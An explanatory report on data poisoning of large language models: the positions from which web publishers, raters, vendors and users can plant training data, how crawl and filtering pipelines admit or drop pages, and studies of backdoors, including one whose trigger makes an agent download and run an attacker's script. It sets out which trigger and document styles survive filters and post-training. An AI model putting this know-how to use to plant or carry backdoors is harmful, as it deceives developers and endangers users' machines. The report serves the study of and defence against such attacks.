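# Who can poison AI training data: attacker positions from web publishers to insiders

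## How training data is gathered and what it means to poison it

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing training examples so that the model trained on them behaves as the poisoner wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the attacker as controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The targets here are large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text from trillions of words that other people wrote. Web publishers supply most of those words, and the rest come from paid workers, specialist companies, ordinary users and the recycled output of older models. Each of these people and companies occupies an attacker position, a place in the data pipeline from which someone can write or change training data.

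### An invented example

Suppose an otter enthusiast publishes several hundred pages of plumbing advice, each containing the phrase "marmalade lighthouse", immediately after which the text switches to otters. A model trained on enough of these pages may learn the association. It would then answer a question about a dripping tap with advice about washers, but write about otters if the question included "marmalade lighthouse". The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase that activates it is called the trigger.

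The enthusiast could instead publish pages asserting that otters invented the tap. This is also poisoning, but without a backdoor. A model that learned the claim might repeat it to anyone who asked about the history of plumbing. The difference matters mostly for detection. A developer who tests a model with ordinary questions has some chance of seeing the false claim but almost no chance of typing a backdoor's trigger. Standard evaluations can therefore miss backdoors, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

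A trigger helps conceal a backdoor, but somebody has to get it into the model's input after training, so the attack requires access at two moments instead of one. The poisoner can type the trigger phrase, put it in a document that the model will later process, or pick one that ordinary users already type, such as a company's name. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) also describes triggers that consist of a concept or a style of sentence rather than a fixed phrase. It distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

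### From the web to a base model

Most developers publish little about their data. The fullest public picture comes from a family of fairly small models, built by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, who released the data for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence of stages. Commercial developers publish the summaries that the EU's AI Act requires, including OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and, for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). These summaries are much less detailed, but they show the same kinds of source.

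Data gathering starts with a crawl, the automated downloading of web pages. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, offers a huge public collection of crawled pages. Pages from its collection make up 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The rest is academic PDFs, code, mathematics and a small amount of Wikipedia. OpenAI and Anthropic both list Common Crawl as a source and run their own crawlers (GPTBot and ClaudeBot), and each puts its training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. Anyone with a website can add text at this stage, as can anyone who comments on someone else's website, edits Wikipedia, uploads code to a public repository or buys a lapsed domain that a dataset still points to.

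Text published on the web may never reach a model's training data, because developers discard most of what they crawl. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and had 9.7 billion left after filtering and removing duplicates. The developer's engineers have direct access to the filters. Outsiders don't, but they can influence a filter that learned from their writing. For example, the classifier that scored Olmo 3's web pages for quality took its examples of good text from public datasets, including one of shared chatbot conversations.

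The remaining text is the training corpus. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict each successive token in this corpus. Olmo 3 then went through midtraining, a further stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A poisoner who publishes a small specialist dataset might have more effect by targeting midtraining than the main corpus, because the same document makes up about sixty times as large a share of the midtraining mix.

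An outsider usually cannot check which sites a commercial developer used. In their public summaries of training data, OpenAI and Anthropic describe the domains they crawled only by type, such as legal resources or mathematics sites. These summaries are also hard to find, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a survey by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. Much of the evidence on poisoning therefore comes from open corpora and from models that researchers trained themselves.

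### From a base model to an assistant

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training, the later stages that turn it into an assistant, uses far less data, from fewer people.

The developer first collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to imitate the responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically get this data from crowdsourcing or open-source contributors and have trouble vetting it. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's documentation for the earlier Claude 4 models, which lists data-labelling services and paid contractors among the sources. Other models also write examples. OpenAI used three of GPT-6 Astra's predecessors, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, to generate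 synthetic data for it, so a flaw planted in an older model could conceivably pass into a newer one.

Developers next collect preference ratings. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and raters, whom the developer pays directly or through a contractor, judge which is better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company finds workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" through data work platforms. A preference record usually holds a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that these records are judgments rather than ground truth, because reasonable people may disagree and a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. A poisoner's dishonest ratings can therefore be hard to tell from honest disagreement.

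Raters cannot judge every answer that a model will ever write, so developers commonly train a second model to stand in for them. This is the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, which converts two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

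P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Only the gap between the scores counts. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices in the data become as probable as possible. Imagine that ten raters compare a plain answer about taps with one that wanders off to otters, and nine prefer the plain one. Taken by itself, that pair is best explained by a gap of about 2.2 points. If two of the nine switch their votes, the best-fitting gap falls to about 0.8. (A real reward model fits many thousands of pairs at once, so the effect of two votes on any one score is harder to predict.)

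The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A rater can therefore change what the assistant writes without writing any example answers, by changing which answers the reward model scores highly. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the compared pairs. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and Olmo 3 was trained with it. A reversed comparison affects the assistant under either method.

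Reinforcement learning on graded tasks comes after that stage or alongside it. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, an automatic check marks the attempt, and training reinforces whatever passed. Whoever writes the task, the reference answer or the checking code decides what counts as success, and therefore what training reinforces. OpenAI says that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, some of it with experienced professionals who supply examples of real office work.

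Finally, users' interactions with current models can become training data for later ones. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions if users allow it, on conversations they submit with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and on its own employees' use of internal versions. According to OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, the company may use interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex unless users opt out.

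*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining, which an outsider can reach by publishing on the web, from later stages, where attacks assume access that arbitrary web participants lack. This distinction fits contractors and vendors well. It fits poorly for user feedback, since anyone with an account can rate a response thumbs up or down, and for instruction data when a developer takes contributions from an open community.

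### Text that a model reads without learning it

Many assistants search the web while they answer. The pages they find are added to the model's input for that conversation but don't change its parameters, the numbers set by training. Planting text for a model to find this way is therefore a different attack from poisoning. NIST classifies it as "resource control", the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model will take in at runtime, and distinguishes this from control of training data. When the planted text contains instructions meant to hijack the model, the attack is an indirect prompt injection.

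A page planted for live search can take effect as soon as a search engine lists it, and it stops working once someone deletes it. A page planted for training has no effect until a developer crawls it, keeps it and trains a model on it, which may take many months. Deleting the page after that does not change the finished model. Anthropic similarly explains that its trained models cannot look up the original training data.

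The same web page can be collected as training data and retrieved by a chatbot's web search, which makes it hard to tell whether an incident involved poisoning. If a chatbot with web search outputs the claim that otters invented the tap and cites the enthusiast's website, this shows only that the search found the page. To argue that the training data was poisoned, an investigator would need to get the same claim with search turned off, and would also want some evidence that it came from the planted pages rather than elsewhere on the web.

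### Five questions for every position

The positions differ so much that a single ranking by danger would hide most of what matters. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. What can this person write? A web publisher controls whole documents but has no say in how the assistant's example answers read. A rater may control nothing except a choice between two answers that a model wrote. A vendor of graded tasks can define what is correct.

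2. How much can they write? One rater works through a limited queue, while a publisher with a script can put out thousands of pages in an afternoon.

3. How much of it survives to training? For web content this is the inclusion probability, the chance that an attempt to plant something on a page ends in the final training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) makes it a central quantity, since modern filters may remove the poison before any model trains on it. If one planted page in fifty survived, a poisoner who needed 250 in the corpus would have to plant 12,500. A vendor faces much better odds, because the developer has paid for the data and means to use it.

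4. What does it do to the model? Fendley and colleagues list several measures, among them how often the planted behaviour appears when it should, how normal the model looks otherwise, and whether the effect persists through further training on clean data. Other poisoners' work can matter too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), one attacker corrupted the example answers and another the preference data. Where a reward model then steered the training, neither attack succeeded alone and the two together did. With DPO their effects added up. An assessment that clears each position separately can therefore be too optimistic.

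5. What does being caught cost them? An anonymous publisher loses a domain name. A rater loses a job, a vendor its customers, and an employee may face prosecution. The answer depends on who would notice, and on whether the trail leads from a strange answer back to a person.

### A number of examples and a share of the data

"How much" in the second question can mean a count, such as 250 poisoned documents, or the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that is poisoned. As a training set grows, the same count becomes a lower rate. The rate also depends on the unit. Academic PDFs make up 13.6% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix by tokens but only about 2% by documents, because papers are long. In preference data the natural unit is the comparison, so a thousand reversed judgments among a hundred thousand make a rate of 1%, however little text they involve.

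Souly and colleagues trained models of several sizes, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Their 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model (600 million parameters) and 0.00016% for the largest (13 billion). The same documents would be roughly 0.000007% of the tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. If a poisoner instead had to supply 0.1% of the tokens, a level that earlier research had assumed, they would need about 7,000 documents of the same average length for the smallest model, 155,000 for the largest and 3.5 million for a corpus like Olmo 3's.

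Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough for an attack to succeed across the training set sizes they tested. This suggests that success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. If so, larger training sets offer no protection and give attackers more places to plant documents. If success depended on the share, attackers would need more documents as training sets grew, and a lone publisher could hardly affect a frontier model.

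## How a web page gets into a training corpus

A poisoner's documents first have to get into the corpus, whether the attack needs a few hundred of them or a fixed share of the total. Suppose the otter enthusiast adds a page about dripping taps to their own small website. A crawler has to find and fetch the page, software has to extract its text, and the text has to pass a series of filters.

Researchers have documented these steps for several corpora that anyone can download. Ettinger and colleagues describe Dolma 3, the data behind Olmo 3. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company Hugging Face built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) does the same for DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens. All three groups took their web pages from Common Crawl.

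### Finding and fetching the page

Crawlers find new pages mostly through links. A crawler fetches a page, collects the addresses it links to, and adds them to a list of pages to fetch later. A site owner can also publish a sitemap, a file that lists the site's pages. Common Crawl uses any sitemap that a site announces, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A sitemap helps only if the crawler visits the site, so if nobody links to the enthusiast's website, Common Crawl may never find it.

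Common Crawl fetches only some of the pages it knows about, taking a sample from most sites. It publishes a new crawl roughly once a month, and the one for October 2026 held 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *Blog*. Thrush (2022) asked how the sampling worked in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl described a database of known addresses that is continually filled by earlier crawls, sitemaps and a small side crawl. The limit on how many of a site's addresses can enter depends on the site's harmonic centrality.

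Harmonic centrality measures how close a site is to the rest of the web. For each other site, it takes one divided by the number of links on the shortest path between the two, then adds up the results. A site one link away from three others and two links away from ten more gets 3 × 1 + 10 × ½ = 8 from those thirteen. Common Crawl also uses PageRank, which gives more weight to links from well-linked sites.

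Before each crawl, the software gives every address in the database a score. By Nagel's account, the score starts from the page's ranking. It goes up a little for each day since the last fetch, and by more if the crawler has never fetched the page. It goes down for each day since the crawler last saw a link to the page, and again if the page turned out to be missing or unchanged. The software drops addresses below a threshold and takes the best of the rest until it reaches the site's limit. An address that the crawler hasn't seen for 13 months leaves the database. (Nagel was writing in 2022, and the details may have changed since.)

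A small site with few links is therefore at a disadvantage, but it can still be included. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports that 479 million of the crawl's 2.10 billion pages, or 23%, had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before. The share was 31% the month before, according to *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026).

### Blocking, and developers' own crawlers

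A site owner can ask crawlers to stay out with a robots.txt file, which names crawlers and the parts of the site they should not fetch. Compliance is voluntary. Common Crawl complies, but its *About* page describes its archive files as immutable once written, so a new rule affects only later crawls. In a September 2026 sample of 668,523 websites, about 13% had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

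OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training (GPTBot) and search (OAI-SearchBot), and a site can block one and allow the other. If a site allows both, OpenAI may fetch a page once and use it for both purposes. A third program, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages when a user asks for them. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its statement that ChatGPT-User follows robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

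None of this gets in a poisoner's way. The rules let publishers refuse crawlers, and a poisoner wants to be crawled. If many reputable publishers block crawlers, a poisoner's share of what remains might even rise slightly. (Some owners who object to crawling serve the crawlers false text instead of blocking them.)

It is much less clear how GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot choose sites. They may differ from Common Crawl in which sites they visit and how often, which *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* acknowledges as a limitation of its estimates.

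### From HTML to plain text

A web server sends a page as HTML, code that contains the text and instructions for displaying it. Many pages also contain JavaScript, programs that the reader's browser runs to load or change parts of the page. Common Crawl saves the HTML as the server sends it and doesn't run the JavaScript. Other crawlers load the page in an automated browser, wait for the scripts to finish, and save the result. Both kinds of crawler get the enthusiast's article if it is in the original HTML, but Common Crawl's copy will lack the article if a script loads it afterwards.

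This difference shuts out most advertisers, who might otherwise be able to plant text on thousands of websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's pages and found no text ads. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders for a script to fill. When the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser, most slots filled, but the ads were usually in separate frames whose text the crawler could not read.

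The next program strips out the code, menus and footers and keeps the main text. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version of its pages, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too many menus and too much boilerplate. Li and colleagues compared three extraction methods by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the output of each. On 22 tasks, the model trained on Common Crawl's version scored 20.7, while those trained on text from two dedicated tools, Resiliparse and Trafilatura, scored 24.1 and 24.5. Li's team chose Resiliparse, which was eight times faster than Trafilatura, and the Olmo 3 team used it too.

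### The filters

The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, from mid-2013 to the end of 2024. The table follows these documents through the whole process. A document here is one saved copy of a page, so a page that Common Crawl fetched in twelve different months counts as twelve documents.

| Step | What it removes | Documents removed (billions) |
|---|---|---|
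| Address blocklist | Adult sites and spam | 2.3 |
| Length limits | Very short and very long pages | 103.4 |
| Symbol limits | Pages with too few letters and digits | 56.5 |
| Repetition limits | Pages that keep repeating themselves | 32.1 |
| Line clean-up | Pages with nothing left after boilerplate lines go | 7.1 |
| Language filter | Pages not in English | 6.2 |
| Sentence checks | Pages with many malformed or heavily capitalised sentences | 9.3 |
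| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 25.9 |
| Near-duplicate removal | Slightly altered copies | 3.0 |
| Repeated-passage removal | Long passages that recur across pages | 0.1 |
| Quality and topic selection | Low-scoring pages, and part of the rest | 6.5 |

The sentence checks left 38.7 billion documents, deduplication left 9.7 billion, and the final training mix contained 3.15 billion. (The published counts for the first seven steps add up to about 3 billion more than these totals imply.) The order of the steps affects the counts, because a page that fails an early test never reaches a later one. The language filter removes relatively few pages partly because it comes near the end.

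The blocklist filters pages by address, removing sites already known for spam or pornography and addresses that contain banned words, so a new plumbing website passes. The language filter is a small classifier that estimates how likely a page is to be in English. FineWeb and Dolma 3 both required a score of at least 0.65.

The other early filters are simple rules about the form of the text. The line clean-up removes phrases such as "items in cart". Penedo and colleagues also removed pages containing "lorem ipsum", the dummy text that designers use to fill a layout. They then compared a better and a worse sample of web text on more than fifty statistics, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation, which gave them 16 candidate rules. They trained models on the filtered data and kept the three rules that most improved the models' test scores. Together, these three rules removed about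 22% of the tokens. An ordinary article about taps, written in paragraphs of normal English, would probably pass all of these rules.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication limits how many copies of one text a poisoner can get into a training corpus. If they published the same page at 250 addresses, Dolma 3's exact deduplication would leave one copy.

To find near-duplicates, the software breaks each document into short overlapping runs of tokens. It then calculates the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. If two pages have 100 distinct runs each and share 90, their similarity is 90/110, or 0.82. If they share 80, it is 80/120, or 0.67. The Olmo 3 team set the threshold at about 0.80 and kept the most recently crawled page in each cluster. To save computing time, they split the documents into 32 groups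 and searched only within each group. If 250 near-copies were spread evenly across the groups, about 32 could remain, one per group.

A final pass removed passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across documents, shortening the corpus by 14%. A trigger such as "marmalade lighthouse" is far too short for this step to catch. Two articles that make the same false claim in different words are not duplicates by any of these measures.

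Unlike Dolma 3, FineWeb removes duplicates only within each Common Crawl release. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across all 96 of their releases at once, which left 4 trillion tokens, but were surprised that models trained on the result were hardly better than without this step. What remained of an old release contained more advertisements and lists of keywords than the text they had removed. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls, so this had removed a disproportionate share of them. The team then deduplicated each release separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. An unchanged page that Common Crawl fetched in ten different months could appear ten times in FineWeb but only once in the deduplicated pool for Dolma 3.

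### Scoring for quality

The remaining text is mostly readable English, and developers use classifiers to pick out the best of it. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and half were examples of good text, taken from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier scores each document by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, and the team kept the top-scoring tenth. Models trained on this selection scored 41.0 on the same set of 22 tasks, compared with 35.7 for models trained on pages chosen for their resemblance to Wikipedia.

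To make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They trained a smaller classifier to imitate the grades and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher. This reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion and shifted its content from business and entertainment towards education and history.

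Dolma 3's filtering is less strict. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages into 24 topics, ranked the pages in each topic by quality, and discarded the bottom 40%. They then sampled from the rest, taking more from the higher-ranked pages.

None of these scores measures whether a page is true. A clear, friendly explanation of a false claim may look much like the Reddit posts the classifiers learned from. In one simulated test in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed all of Dolma 3's filters, though the score was for the whole page, not just the comment.

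The published counts give a rough estimate of a page's chances of entering the corpus once Common Crawl has fetched it. About 15% of documents passed the early filters, and about 33% of the documents left after deduplication reached the final mix. Deduplication doesn't remove a unique page, so its average chance is about 15% × 33%, or one in twenty. This is close to the roughly 4% that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* implies for pages where someone has already planted a comment. The average includes many junk pages, so a competent article about taps should do considerably better.

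### Rewriting by a model

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Dolma 3's main corpus contains no rewritten text, but more than half of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix come from synthetic sources, several of which are rewritten web pages. For example, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and the Chinese model Qwen3 rewrote web pages about mathematics.

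Rewriting a document usually removes a backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* planted each of four kinds of poison in 257 to 310 documents, then used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Passages that paired a trigger with gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents. In documents that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the trigger survived in 6.7%, although the content of the answer survived in 70%. Plain claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65%.

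By the same logic, paraphrasing the enthusiast's page would probably remove "marmalade lighthouse" but keep the claim that otters invented the tap. However, the triggers in this experiment were meaningless strings, and a trigger that fit naturally in the text, such as a company's name, might be more likely to survive.

### Why the filters miss deliberate poison

Developers judge a filter by how well models trained on the filtered data perform. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models to compare versions of their data, and kept a step if it improved test scores. A few hundred poisoned pages among billions would hardly change those scores, particularly if they affected the model only when a trigger was present. This method therefore gives developers no reason to keep a filter that catches poison and no sign that they need one.

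Cost also limits what filters can check. The Olmo 3 team spent about $11,300 running the early filters, or roughly one dollar per 22 million documents. At that price, a filter can count symbols and look up addresses, but it cannot check facts or determine why somebody wrote a page.

Developers search for particular content when they know what it looks like. Li and colleagues looked for questions from two standard tests, so that their models wouldn't see the answers in advance, and the FineWeb team masked email addresses. But developers don't know what a poisoner's trigger or false claim will look like, so they can't search for it in the same way. Some hostile text is easier to recognise. Common Crawl found a few prompt injections in 584,107 llms.txt files, which website owners write for language models to read, but it found them after it had archived the files.

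### What closed developers do

Dolma 3, FineWeb and DCLM show what is normal among researchers who publish their methods. Companies often treat theirs as what Penedo and colleagues call "closely guarded trade secrets", even when they release the models for download, as Meta did with Llama 3.

Companies' private pipelines probably overlap a good deal with the open ones. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study that found at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 used filtered versions of its data, and Meta used a classifier for educational quality on Llama 3's data. But outsiders generally don't know whether a company's crawler runs JavaScript, how strict its filters are, or how often it repeats the pages it favors. A company could also be screening for poison without announcing it, since an announcement would help poisoners, and studying the open pipelines can't settle whether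 any company does.

### What the publisher controls

The enthusiast fully controls the wording of the page, and can also put the article in plain HTML, publish a sitemap and leave crawlers unblocked. They can write as many pages as they like, but Common Crawl may not fetch more as a result. The June 2026 crawl included an average of 51 pages from each of 40.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). If a new site had a thousand pages and few links to it, Common Crawl would probably skip most of them.

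Developers decide how much weight a page gets. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and used the results to set the proportions for the real corpus, which gave science and software a much larger share than they have on the web. They also repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. If a page repeated seven times affected a model as much as seven separate pages, 36 planted pages in that top group would have the effect of 252. However, the enthusiast could not arrange for the planted pages to be in that group and would not know if they were.

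The publisher also can't control when a page enters the corpus. Common Crawl stores the text of each page, so a page from 2014 could still enter Dolma 3 ten years later, even if its author had since taken it down. (Datasets that store only addresses are exposed to later changes to the pages.) Dolma 3's web data stopped at 31 December 2024, a year before the Olmo 3 paper came out, so a page published in January 2025 would have missed the corpus.

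## How many planted documents it takes to change a model

If some of the otter enthusiast's pages pass the filters and enter the corpus, their effect on the model depends on how many there are, how they are written, and what training follows. Researchers study this by training their own small models on data they poison directly, which skips the crawl and the filters.

### The first tests

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison planted in pretraining survives the later training that produces a chatbot. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. The poisoned documents imitated chats and came in four kinds. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with harmful requests.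 The fourth had no trigger and favoured one product over another or made a false claim, such as that California is larger than Texas.

After the models went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts, while the models behaved normally without the trigger. The attack on safety training failed. Poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

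Zhang and colleagues also tried lower poisoning rates for the gibberish attack, and it still survived at 0.001% of tokens, or one million tokens. But every model had trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether the percentage of poisoned tokens mattered or the absolute number.

### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the dataset. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72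 models.

The researchers chose gibberish output as the planted behaviour because they could measure it without any post-training. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. To test a model, they gave it 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing among at each step, so gibberish scores higher than fluent text. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack.

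The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. It worked on the largest model even though that model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Halving or doubling the clean text for the smaller models made little difference.

The study tested three document counts, including 250, so 250 is not an exact threshold. According to the curves in Anthropic's account of the study, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to fail a little over halfway through training, after about 140 of the 250 documents. The smallest model began to fail about three quarters of the way through, after roughly 190. The threshold for this attack is probably between 100 and 250 documents.

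Souly's team then tried another behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and added examples that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% of examples, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The main exception was that each poisoned example had less effect when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters. Perhaps the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. A web publisher's pages would normally be scattered through the corpus, which favours the poisoner.

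Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The team also planted the German behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time once there were between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. By the formulas the team fitted to these results, an attack on a dataset 100 times larger would need only about three to five more poisoned examples.

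Other settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90. When all of Llama's poisoned examples came first, the clean fine-tuning that followed eventually removed the backdoor.

### What the 250-document result leaves open

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives realistic post-training. They did run a small test on the German one, by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This cut the backdoor's success to almost zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was an easy test for the defender, though, since a developer would not usually know which behaviour to train against. (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites the study as evidence that such backdoors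 survive fine-tuning and DPO, but Souly's team reports no such result.)

The study also leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complicated behaviour. Two of the organisations behind it drew somewhat different lessons. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* stresses that attacks could be more feasible than people had believed. Anthropic agrees, but argues that the result is more useful to defenders than to attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty was always getting text into the training data at all. It points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. This might work, since developers split long documents into several training sequences, but the study did not test it.

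### A backdoor that runs commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a much more harmful behaviour and tracked it through full post-training. Its models were agents that carry out requests by issuing commands on the user's computer. The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so a model that has memorised one fixed command can do many different things.

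The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They trained each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Post-training used no poisoned data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on roughly 140,000 examples, then DPO on safety preferences, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

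The study compared two kinds of trigger. The first was ordinary text, namely any file path containing a particular company's name. People working on that company's machines would supply this trigger, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant it after training. The second was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a support ticket.

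The team wrote about 1,000 test requests for each trigger and gave the agent 32 tries at each request. The 32-try columns show the share of requests on which it issued the malicious command at least once. The single-try columns show how often it did so on a single try.

| Model size | Ordinary path, 32 tries | Ordinary path, single try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
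| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These figures are averages over three training runs, and results varied considerably between runs. With the ordinary path and 32 tries, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, and the 4-billion-parameter model from 87.9% to 96.7%.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, supervised fine-tuning, made the backdoor succeed far more often. For the largest model and the ordinary path, average success over 32 tries was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end. After pretraining, the model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Fine-tuning taught it that format, which let it act on what it had learned from the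 poisoned documents.

The post-trained models never issued the malicious command on 300 standard command-line requests without a trigger. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string requests, they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts. The study reports no matching test for the ordinary trigger, such as the same request with another company's name in the path. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on general benchmarks (58.5% and 58.3% at the largest size), so a routine capability test would not have revealed the poisoning.

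The large gap between the two triggers is partly due to the requests that contained them. Requests with the ordinary path asked the agent to set something up, so downloading and running a script was a fairly natural response. Requests with the rare string were for unrelated jobs such as searching files, and the researchers had deliberately excluded downloads and installations. The 92.7% figure therefore comes from a situation that is favourable to the attacker but also realistic.

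### Why stating a rule worked better than showing it

All the figures in the table come from documents that state the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if it were a technical fact. The researchers also tried sample dialogues, in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. After post-training, at the largest size, the dialogues gave 3.2% success over 32 tries with the ordinary path, compared with 92.7% for prose. With the rare string, the dialogues gave 0.0% and prose gave 10.5%.

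The enthusiast has the same choice. They could publish made-up chats in which someone writes "marmalade lighthouse" and a chatbot starts talking about otters, or articles claiming that plumbers use "marmalade lighthouse" to ask for information about otters. The chats teach the model a habit of responding, which post-training may overwrite with many thousands of conversations containing normal responses. Those conversations don't contradict the supposed fact about the world that the articles teach, and it can still affect what the model does.

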